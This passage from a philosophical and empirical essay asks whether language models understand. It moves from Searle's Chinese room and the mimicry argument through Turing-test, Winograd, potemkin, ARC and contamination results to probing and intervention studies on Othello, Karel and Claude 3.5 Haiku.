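Here *N* is the number of independent answers and *C* is the length of the description. A multiplication table for the numbers up to 10 takes about 700 bits, and one for the numbers up to 100 takes about 70,000. But the small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying gives every answer in the large one and infinitely many more. Choi says a system "memorizes" if its description has to grow with the number of answers, and "knows" if its description stays the same length while the answers increase without limit. By this standard, a table never knows anything, while a short multiplication program knows multiplication. Choi thinks language models and human brains know things in the same sense.

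This distinguishes a table from a method well, but it's less convincing as an answer to Searle. Choi says that wherever someone can specify which answers are correct, it refutes the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics. Choi gets this result by treating meaning in those areas as the right choice and ordering of operations. Searle's objection was that the man can perform the right operations in the right order without knowing what they are about. Choi leaves out consciousness and defers a full account of understanding to other work.

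### Is it enough not to be a table?

Ruling out a lookup table shows that a system computes its answers by some more compact method. This is a fairly low standard. A pocket calculator meets it for sums, and SAM would meet it within its small domain, because it could apply its restaurant script to stories its programmers had never seen.

Block describes a machine that simulates your body instead of looking up answers in a table. It starts with the position and velocity of every particle in you and calculates how they will move. Because this includes the particles in your typing fingers, the machine can produce whatever you would say. Block thinks it isn't doing philosophy when you would be, because it is only calculating the paths of particles. Searle would say the same, but a functionalist could reply that the simulation also reproduces the organisation of your brain. Block made a similar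 claim about a robot that worked from a description of someone's psychology, but Shieber reports that Block later thought his claim about the robot went too far.

None of this affects Searle's own argument, since his rule book isn't a table. Shieber doesn't try to answer Searle, whose argument he finds "too woolly to argue against".

Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt distinguish between logical and empirical versions of strong AI. On the logical version, anything that passes the Turing test must understand. Block's machine, Blockhead, is a counterexample to this even though nobody could build it. But because it can't be built, it doesn't threaten the empirical version, which concerns only programs that people can really write. Similarly, the logical possibility that the man next door is a hologram is no reason to doubt that he's there.

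The question for a particular machine is which of the possible ways of producing good answers it uses. A language model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.6 × 10¹² bits, which is far too small for a table of every possible conversation. But it can contain long memorised passages, millions of shortcuts that work for familiar questions, and some general methods, all at once. A sensible reply might come from any of these.

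### Training on the words that show understanding

When a child explains in her own words why ice floats, we take it as a sign that she understands, because children who don't understand can rarely do it. Developers train language models on enormous numbers of such explanations, along with the questions teachers ask to catch out pupils who have only memorised the answer. Turing's dialogue about the summer's day appears in many books and web pages, so a chatbot that says "a spring day" wouldn't scan may have thought about the metre, or it may be repeating Turing.

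In 2024, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober developed a general version of this worry about consciousness, which they call the mimicry argument. In biology, a mimic has a feature because it resembles a feature of another creature that observers treat as a sign of something else. A hoverfly has black and yellow stripes because wasps have them and birds treat stripes as a sign of a sting. Once you know an insect is a mimic, its stripes are no longer a good reason to expect a sting.

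Applied to a language model, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. We treat humanlike talk as a sign of consciousness, because in people the two go together.
2. A language model talks like a human because its makers trained it to match human text.
3. So the resemblance is already explained, whether or not the model is conscious.
4. Its humanlike talk therefore doesn't entitle us to assume that it is conscious.

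Schwitzgebel and Pober don't conclude that the model lacks consciousness. They also think we should treat aliens differently, because nobody designed aliens to resemble us. If aliens talk and build spaceships, we should assume they are conscious, because otherwise we would have to be strangely lucky to be the conscious ones. This answers the other-minds reply better than Searle does, because the same conversation can be good evidence from one speaker and poor evidence from another, depending on how each came to talk that way.

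How far this argument applies to understanding depends on what understanding is. If it requires experience, the whole argument applies. If it is an ability, a system can fake it only up to a point. A hoverfly can have stripes without a sting, but it couldn't imitate a wasp's flight perfectly without being able to fly. Similarly, a machine that feels nothing can easily print "ouch", but a machine that solves one unfamiliar problem after another must have some way of solving them. If understanding consists in having the right internal representations, the argument gives us reason to suspect shortcuts, especially on questions that people have often answered in writing.

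While both grandmasters are at their boards, Jones's moves in the chess trick are no evidence that he can play. If he still wins after they go home, he can play. A similar test for a language model would use questions to which nobody has written the answer, or anything close to it. The mimicry argument also applies less to abilities that a model gains when developers reward it for correct answers, because that training rewards success rather than resemblance.

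A mimic can also have the property it appears to have. The viceroy butterfly looks like the monarch, which tastes bad to birds, and for about a century biologists used the viceroy as a standard example of a harmless mimic. In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower removed the wings from both kinds and fed the bodies to red-winged blackbirds. The birds disliked the viceroys about as much as the monarchs. They had to taste the butterflies to find this out, because the wings' appearance could not have shown it.

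### Asking the model whether it understands

A model's own statement that it understands is even weaker evidence than its other answers. How strongly a statement supports a claim depends on how much likelier the statement is if the claim is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the statement if the model understands ÷ chance of the statement if it doesn't)

Suppose you think the odds that a model understands physics are 1 to 4, and it then outputs "I understand physics". If the probability of that output is 95 per cent whether or not the model understands, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The ratio is probably close to 1 for language models, because their training text is full of people saying "I see" and "Yes, I understand", and a model can easily reproduce these words without understanding any physics.

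The same reasoning applies when a model denies that it understands. Developers can train a model to say that it is only a program with no real understanding, and it would then say so whatever was going on inside it. With other training, or an instruction to play a different part, it might claim the opposite. It is therefore a mistake to quote a chatbot's denial as proof that Searle was right, or its claim to understand as proof that he was wrong.

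People's reports about themselves aren't perfect either, but they are more reliable. A pupil who says "I understand" and then fails every question soon learns to say it more carefully. Developers can train a model in a similar way, by rewarding it for saying "I'm not sure" about questions it then gets wrong. Its remarks would then help us judge how likely its answers were to be correct, but they wouldn't show whether it understood those answers in any sense beyond getting them right.

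The Chinese room's answers about its own understanding would be no more reliable. If someone asked in Chinese whether it understood Chinese, the man inside would hand back a fluent "Of course I do", because a native speaker would say that, but if asked in English he would say he didn't know a word of Chinese.

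## What have behavioural tests of language models shown?

Language models can now pass the standard Turing test, which involves an interrogator, a person and a machine. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported this in 2025 from an experiment at UC San Diego. The result is weaker evidence about understanding than one might hope, because the same model passed or failed depending on how the researchers told it to behave.

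### The same model with two prompts

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) had used a simpler version of the test. Each participant chatted with one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was a person. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA (a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist) 22 per cent of the time, and real people only 67 per cent of the time.

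*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts from the later experiment, reports that 284 participants each played eight five-minute rounds. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen gave some models a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, that of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

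| Machine | Prompt | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | With persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% |

A perfect imitation of a person would score about 50 per cent, because the interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so the interrogators were noticing some difference between it and the real person but drawing the wrong conclusion.

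The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights. If GPT-4.5 understands English or physics, it presumably understands them with either prompt, so most of the difference must come from its manner. ELIZA's score also suggests that manner matters, since it was slightly higher than that of GPT-4o, which could have explained how ELIZA works. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability can reply, correctly, that playing a shy young person is itself an ability and that a persona prompt would have been useless to ELIZA. But playing a persona is a small part of what we expect from someone who understands.

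In the 2024 experiment, too, Jones and Bergen found that style and social or emotional cues mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. *Inverse Turing Bench* reports no consistent link between the interrogators' accuracy and how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots.

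*Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games against a machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment. Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right only 70 per cent of the time by about 2000 came true about 25 years late, when they were right only 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

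### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a machine couldn't pass by charm or evasion. In 2011 he proposed a set of multiple-choice questions, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. He named them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972:

- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they *feared* violence.
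- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they *advocated* violence.

"They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The sentences differ by only one word and have the same grammar, so to work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about what councils worry about and why they refuse permits. Levesque and his colleagues looked for sentences that people would understand without noticing the ambiguity, and that a program couldn't resolve by counting which words often appear together.

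At first the test worked as they had hoped. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58 per cent right, far below the 90 per cent it needed for the main prize. But by 2019 a language model had reached about 90 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, after researchers trained it further on tens of thousands of similar ones.

Some schemas had turned out to be easier than they looked. In one, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through the roof of a house, and now it has to be removed (or, in the other version, repaired). People remove trees and repair roofs, so a program could use those associations to work out what "it" refers to without using the rest of the story.

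In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues later accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had the common sense it was supposed to require. The tree and the roof are a specific fault that anyone can check, so this is more than a refusal to accept the result. It can still look like changing the standard afterwards, especially as Levesque had originally claimed that anything that answered such questions properly would be thinking in the full sense. And a flaw in the old collection can't explain why a present-day chatbot will usually resolve a sentence of this kind that you have just made up.

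### Defining a concept and then misusing it

A language model might correctly say that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then fail to recognise one, which we wouldn't expect of a pupil who gave the same definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind the façades.

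Their argument begins with the reason exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people fall into only a few of them. Someone may think the middle line has eight syllables, and all her haikus will then be wrong in the same way. An examiner needs only enough questions to catch the mistakes that people really make. In symbols:

- An interpretation *f* of a concept labels every relevant example as right (1) or wrong (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation.
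- *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have, and *F*ₗ is the set that language models might have.
- A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in *F*ₕ, and who answers them all correctly, must have *f*\*.
- A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation isn't *f*\*.

An exam that tests whether people understand a concept will also work for models if models misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do. But if models can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, they may pass an exam on haikus without understanding what a haiku is.

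Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify possible examples of each concept, to produce examples under given constraints, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed on 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the edits. They got just over a quarter of the classification questions wrong, which the researchers report as a rate of 0.55 because they doubled the share of wrong answers so that pure guessing would score 1.

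A definition alone may be too easy a test, since definitions are common in textbooks. When the researchers also required a model to classify examples correctly first, its later answers were only modestly more reliable.

They also checked whether models' answers were consistent. For example, a model would write a slant rhyme and, in a separate conversation, judge whether it was one. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about a third of cases, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. In a further test, a Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when shown it again.

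This is the behaviour we would expect from Tom, the tourist with the phrasebook, if one page gave the definition and another gave bad examples. A model that used a single representation of slant rhyme for both tasks should succeed at both or make matching mistakes. But the study's claim that no person would make these mistakes is based on a selection of failures that look inhuman. It lacks an important comparison with a group of people who answered the same questions. Some questions also leave room for disagreement. For example, to test the psychological concepts, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a web forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

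The models are also old, so these rates can't be treated as facts about AI today. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how far the models in academic studies trail the best ones available, and notes that researchers can now use reasoning settings and tools that didn't exist when many earlier evaluations began.

### The right answer by the wrong rule

A model can also give a correct answer for a reason that has little to do with what the question was meant to test. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in visual puzzles that use the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

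The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside". The models usually received each grid as a table of digits, with one digit for each colour. They had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended idea.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two on the list. This rule fits all the examples by coincidence, but it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the rarest numbers in order and took the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer.

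OpenAI's o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right when it could also run Python code, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people managed at their first attempt. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or mistaken rule. The figure was the same for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, only 29.2 per cent of o3's grids were right, but 40 per cent of its rules were correct and captured the intended idea. It often found the rule but made mistakes in drawing the grid. Counting correct grids therefore overestimated o3's grasp of the ideas in the first format and underestimated it with pictures.

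The comparison with people is less reliable than these percentages make it look. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules behind roughly 19 per cent of people's correct grids, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would have been about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That's unlikely, but the true figure could well be higher than 7 per cent. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models saw tables of digits. A rule like "take the second smallest" comes naturally to someone looking at digits, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the tables would use such rules too.

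The model might also have made up its stated rule afterwards, but the rule and the grid agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. The study therefore gives good evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee that a model used the intended concept. It gives weaker evidence that models lack concepts people have, because the digits were a real pattern in the models' input.

### Familiar problems with one detail changed

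Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether a child can keep track of what somebody else believes. A child might be told that Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, then asked what Sam thinks it contains. The correct answer is chocolate, because Sam can only go by the label. Children usually learn to answer such questions correctly between the ages of four and six.

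GPT-4 did well on many tasks of this kind, but the tasks and their answers had been in print for years. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review attempts to avoid this problem. In one, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old. Another group built a new set of tests, on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points lower than people.

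The psychologist Tomer Ullman instead made small changes to the familiar stories. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that such models probably did not understand other minds.

A 2025 study by Pi and colleagues found another explanation for many of these errors. A model that has learned only from text may fail to work out that a person can see what's in a transparent bag. When the researchers stated that the person could see the contents, many of the errors disappeared. According to Keller and Eisenmann, this suggests that the models often had trouble with the physical world rather than with beliefs.

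But the added sentence may also have helped by making the story less like the famous one. Putting a transparent container in a story that doesn't resemble any false-belief task could separate these explanations. If the model fails there too, the cause is too little knowledge of transparency, but if it succeeds, the familiar wording was probably misleading it. Either way, GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its failure is no evidence about the models of 2026.

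Researchers have altered arithmetic problems in the same way. GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers released in 2024, turns school word problems into templates so that the names and numbers can change while the method stays the same. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites it as evidence that small variations could disrupt a model's performance. The Apple team also added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

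Subtracting them makes no sense to anyone who pictures the kiwis. In ordinary schoolbook problems, however, nearly every number matters, so the shortcut of using them all usually works. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their mistakes show what an altered problem can reveal but don't establish how a current model would answer it.

### The same weaknesses in newer models?

By 2026 the best models were solving most of the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. For their benchmark PotARCin, Beger and colleagues adapted the potemkin idea to these puzzles and tried it on five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, a model had to do five things besides solving it:

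- write a program that carries out the rule;
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it.

The proprietary models solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way. But the five models passed all the extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. Models also contradicted rules they had stated correctly. On 50 new puzzles that had never been public, they passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time.

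Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵) if its failures were unrelated. The researchers report this kind of figure for comparison. They ran most models at low reasoning effort to save money, so the results don't show the best the models could do. The new puzzles were unfamiliar and probably also harder than the old ones. The researchers didn't run a formal study with people. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it produced the right grid, which doesn't show how many people would pass all five tasks.

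Even so, in two runs on the same 400 puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed all the tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were the same. Someone who has grasped a rule may slip occasionally, but we wouldn't expect her to fail a fifth of the puzzles she had solved before and solve about as many that she had failed.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency more simply. They generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the ConceptARC ideas, with ten test grids for each rule. They tested only models with public weights, which excludes the strongest models. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93 per cent of the rules, but all ten for only 23 per cent.

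If the model grasped each rule either completely or not at all, it would get all ten grids right for about 63 per cent of the rules. If it had the same 63 per cent chance on every grid, whatever the rule, it would get all ten right for about 1 per cent of them. The real figure lies between these two, so the model seems to grasp some rules firmly and many others only partly. It had the most trouble with counting and with judging whether things were the same or different. People might not get ten out of ten on every rule either, since they solved only 73 per cent of the original puzzles at the first attempt.

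The models averaged 54 per cent on the old ConceptARC puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. The old puzzles have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data. But the new puzzles may be harder, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to memorisation.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, is easier to establish in other cases. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming problems, and found that leading models had seen some of them in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination had therefore raised the scores, while the faulty tests had lowered them.

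Similarly, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that physicists traced 63 per cent of the apparent errors they audited to faults in the benchmarks. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 per cent of the problems in every set at least once in four attempts. Apparent mistakes therefore need checking before they are used as evidence that a model doesn't understand physics.

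The most striking results of 2026 come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, whereas the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

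| Harness (the software that connects the model to the game) | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for models from every company | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

Both scores come from the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show that the model improved. The standard score is the one to compare with other companies' models. The higher score, 99.9 per cent, shows what the model can do when its harness gives it better help in keeping track of earlier moves. Even if that score belongs to the model and harness together, the help doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, since a chess player can write down the moves and still understand the game.

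Nobody could have predicted this in March from the 0.5 per cent. Because a player has to learn each game by playing it, a good score is much better evidence of a general ability than one on published questions. But the score doesn't show which concepts the model used, and a model might win by using the equivalent of "take the second smallest".

### People misapply concepts too

Failures like these count against a model's understanding only if people who understand don't fail in the same way. Quite often they do.

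In the 1990s the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that his students could recite Newton's third law and use it in textbook problems. But when he asked them about a heavy truck hitting a small car, many said the truck exerted the larger force, although the law implies that the forces are equal. If a language model could recite a law but misapplied it like this, we would call the failure a potemkin.

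People also overlook small changes to familiar questions. When psychologists asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answered "two", although they knew it was Noah. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake when it was told that the bag was transparent but still gave the answer to the original question.

The kiwi error has an even closer human parallel. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. More than three-quarters of the 97 pupils combined the numbers to give an answer, often 36. Like the models, they had learned from school problems that they were meant to do something with the numbers.

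We would say that these children understood some things about addition, and Mazur's students some things about forces, and that both sometimes answered without thinking. The same description might fit a language model, but the human mistakes here have an explanation that predicts further mistakes. A student who thinks that heavier things push harder will probably also be wrong about a lorry hitting a bicycle. Mancoridis and colleagues are right that this regularity makes exams useful. If a model answers the truck question correctly and the lorry question wrongly, and does the reverse the next day, no single misconception explains it. GPT-5.4's changing list of puzzles looks more like this than like the students' mistakes, though we would need people's results from two attempts to be sure.

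### What makes a test informative

Good test results are stronger evidence of understanding when the questions are new. This matters most to someone who thinks of understanding as an ability, because a remembered answer shows only an ability to remember. Rewording a familiar problem isn't enough, and another transparent bag question would be familiar by now, so it helps to invent a new rule as well as a new example. The new questions also have to be as difficult as the old ones, since a lower score might otherwise reflect only the added difficulty.

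Researchers can alter a test problem in two ways. The first is to change surface details, such as renaming Oliver as Olivia, while keeping the problem the same. A model that understands should then give the same answer. The second, which Ullman used, is to keep the wording nearly the same but change the problem, so that the correct answer changes too. A model that ignored small details would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, while a model that changed its answer after any alteration would do the reverse. Using both tests is therefore more informative than using either alone, both about the model's ability and about whether it represents the situation or reacts to familiar phrases.

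Consistency across tasks is better evidence about representations than any single answer, because answers that depend on one belief, like Nadia's about ice, are right or wrong together. PotARCin applies this idea to puzzles. Another test could apply it by teaching a model something false and checking which of its other answers change. The number of tasks matters, because even a small chance of a mistake on each one makes a perfect score unlikely when there are many. People should take the same tests, so that we know how often someone who understands would pass.

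A model's pattern of errors can reveal a rule that can't be identified from its correct answers. Gemini's rule about sizes and colour numbers gave the same answers as the intended rule on every example in the puzzle, and a different answer only on the new grid. A good test therefore includes cases where the likely shortcuts and the intended rule give different answers, and its results include which wrong answer the model gave. This evidence again bears mostly on the representational account, and it is limited because two quite different processes can make the same mistakes.

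If understanding comes in several kinds and degrees, a single score can't capture it. In the PotARCin results, Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest puzzles in the ordinary way, but it wasn't the worst at the five extra tasks. We can't usefully compare how well two such models understand the puzzles until we say what we want them to do. None of these improvements helps someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience, since a model could pass every test above, with new questions and perfect consistency, whether or not it felt anything.

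## What does looking inside language models add?

Two people can make the same mistake for different reasons. A child who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry the one will write 85. So will someone who knows that the answer ends in 5 but guesses that it is in the eighties. You can't tell from the answer alone which of them wrote it. With a language model, researchers can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and run it again. Nobody can do this to a brain in nearly as much detail.

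Researchers can have all the numbers in a language model without knowing what they do. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the chips, wrote the software and chose the training goal, yet often can't explain how a trained network solves a particular problem. This is called the black-box problem, and researchers study it with two main methods.

### Reading a state and changing it

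*Probing* tests whether a network's internal states contain a particular piece of information. Researchers run the network on many texts, for example some about Texas and some not, and record the numbers at one layer. They then train a separate, smaller program, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether a text is about Texas. If the probe does well on new texts, the numbers carry that information.

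*Intervention* means changing an internal state while the network is running and seeing how its output changes. If the network uses a state that represents Texas, replacing it with one that represents California should change the answers that depend on it and leave the others unchanged. Probing helps answer David Bau's question about what information a network holds, but showing which information the network uses requires intervention.

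Probing alone is weak evidence, partly because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. The crumbs on a desk carry information about its owner's lunch, but the desk doesn't use it. The probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose a network stored only the list of moves in a board game. A powerful probe, trained on thousands of lists paired with the correct positions, could learn the rules and work out each position from the moves. It would get excellent results, but the knowledge of the game would be in the probe, not the network.

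### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so you can't read the position directly from a list of moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board.

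Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as GPT only on lists of moves from Othello games, with each move written as a token such as E3. They didn't give it the rules, a board, or the information that B4 is next to C4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

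They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. A linear probe, which can do little more than take weighted sums of the numbers, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A more powerful probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so the probe probably wasn't working out the board by itself. But an untrained network may also keep a poorer record of the moves, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

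The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's reading changed for one square, then let the network continue. They tested 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game and 1,000 that can't. If the change had had no effect, the network's predicted moves would have differed from the legal moves on the altered board by about 2.6 per position. The average difference was 0.12 for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones. The impossible positions are especially informative because no game in the training data could have contained them.

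*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells a story Kenneth Li used to explain the result. A crow outside the window hears two friends calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. On its perch you find two kinds of seed arranged in a grid that matches the board. You rearrange a few seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new position. It would be hard to deny that the crow was using the seeds to keep track of the game.

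Neel Nanda and colleagues strengthened the result in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes had looked for black and white discs. But the network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is more useful to it than the disc's colour. When the researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, linear probes worked well, and such simple probes could hardly have computed the board state from the moves alone. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

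The network doesn't rely only on its internal model of the board, though. Nanda and colleagues found hints that it has several ways of choosing legal moves near the end of a game. According to Beckmann and Queloz, later researchers found parts of it that track how long the game has lasted and favour edge squares near the end. The network was also trained only on Othello. It shows that learning to predict the next token can produce an internal model of the situation the tokens describe, but not that a chatbot has such a model of restaurants.

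### A probe trained on the wrong meanings

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes a more direct way to separate what a network represents from what the probe learns. It uses Karel, a teaching language whose programs move a robot around a grid. The study's programs use only five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

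Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of "before" and "after" grids, followed by a program that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The text never showed where the robot was halfway through the program. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who devised the octopus argument, had accepted that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers built in the ability to interpret the tests, which nobody had done for this network.

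While the network wrote a program, a probe predicted from its internal states where the robot would be at that point in the program, which way it would face and whether there would be an obstacle ahead. In the second half of training, the probe became more accurate as the network wrote correct programs more often. But perhaps the network stored only a list of instructions, and the probe learned to work out what they did.

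To find out, Jin and Rinard kept the model's internal states the same and changed what the instructions meant. In a mirrored version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In a scrambled version, "turn right" made the robot move forward, "move" made it turn left, and so on. They then trained new probes to read from the old states where the robot would go under the new meanings. These positions should have been harder for the probes to learn than the original ones if the states represented the robot's real position, but just as easy if the states contained only a list of instructions.

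| Probe | True meanings | Mirrored | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

These figures combine each probe's accuracy on the robot's position, direction and obstacles. All three probes did best with the true meanings, so the network seems to represent something about what the instructions do. The mirrored version was only slightly harder, as one would expect, because anyone who knows the robot's real path can usually work out its mirror image.

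The table also shows why a high probe score can mislead. The most powerful probe still scored 76 per cent with meanings the network had not been trained on, so the probe must have been doing much of the interpretation itself. Jin and Rinard call their method an intervention, but they changed the meanings, not the network's states. Their control shows that the network holds information about the robot, but not that the network uses it.

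### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The networks for Othello and Karel are tiny, and each handles only one subject. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. In one experiment, they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have remembered that the words "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" go together, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

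Their method starts by training a "replacement model", which imitates parts of the original but consists of features that are easier to interpret. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Researchers then trace which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer. Because the replacement is only an approximation, the resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening in the original. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method in detail.

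The diagram for this question showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for capitals, activated others that made "Austin" more likely. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople".

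If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas would not have changed its answer. But the diagram also included a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised link probably contributed. The evidence for a single representation of Texas would be stronger if the same replacement also changed the model's answers about the state's governor and largest city.

The method also worked unusually well on this example. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A clear diagram of how the model answers one question is therefore weak evidence of how it answers others.

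### How the model added 36 and 59

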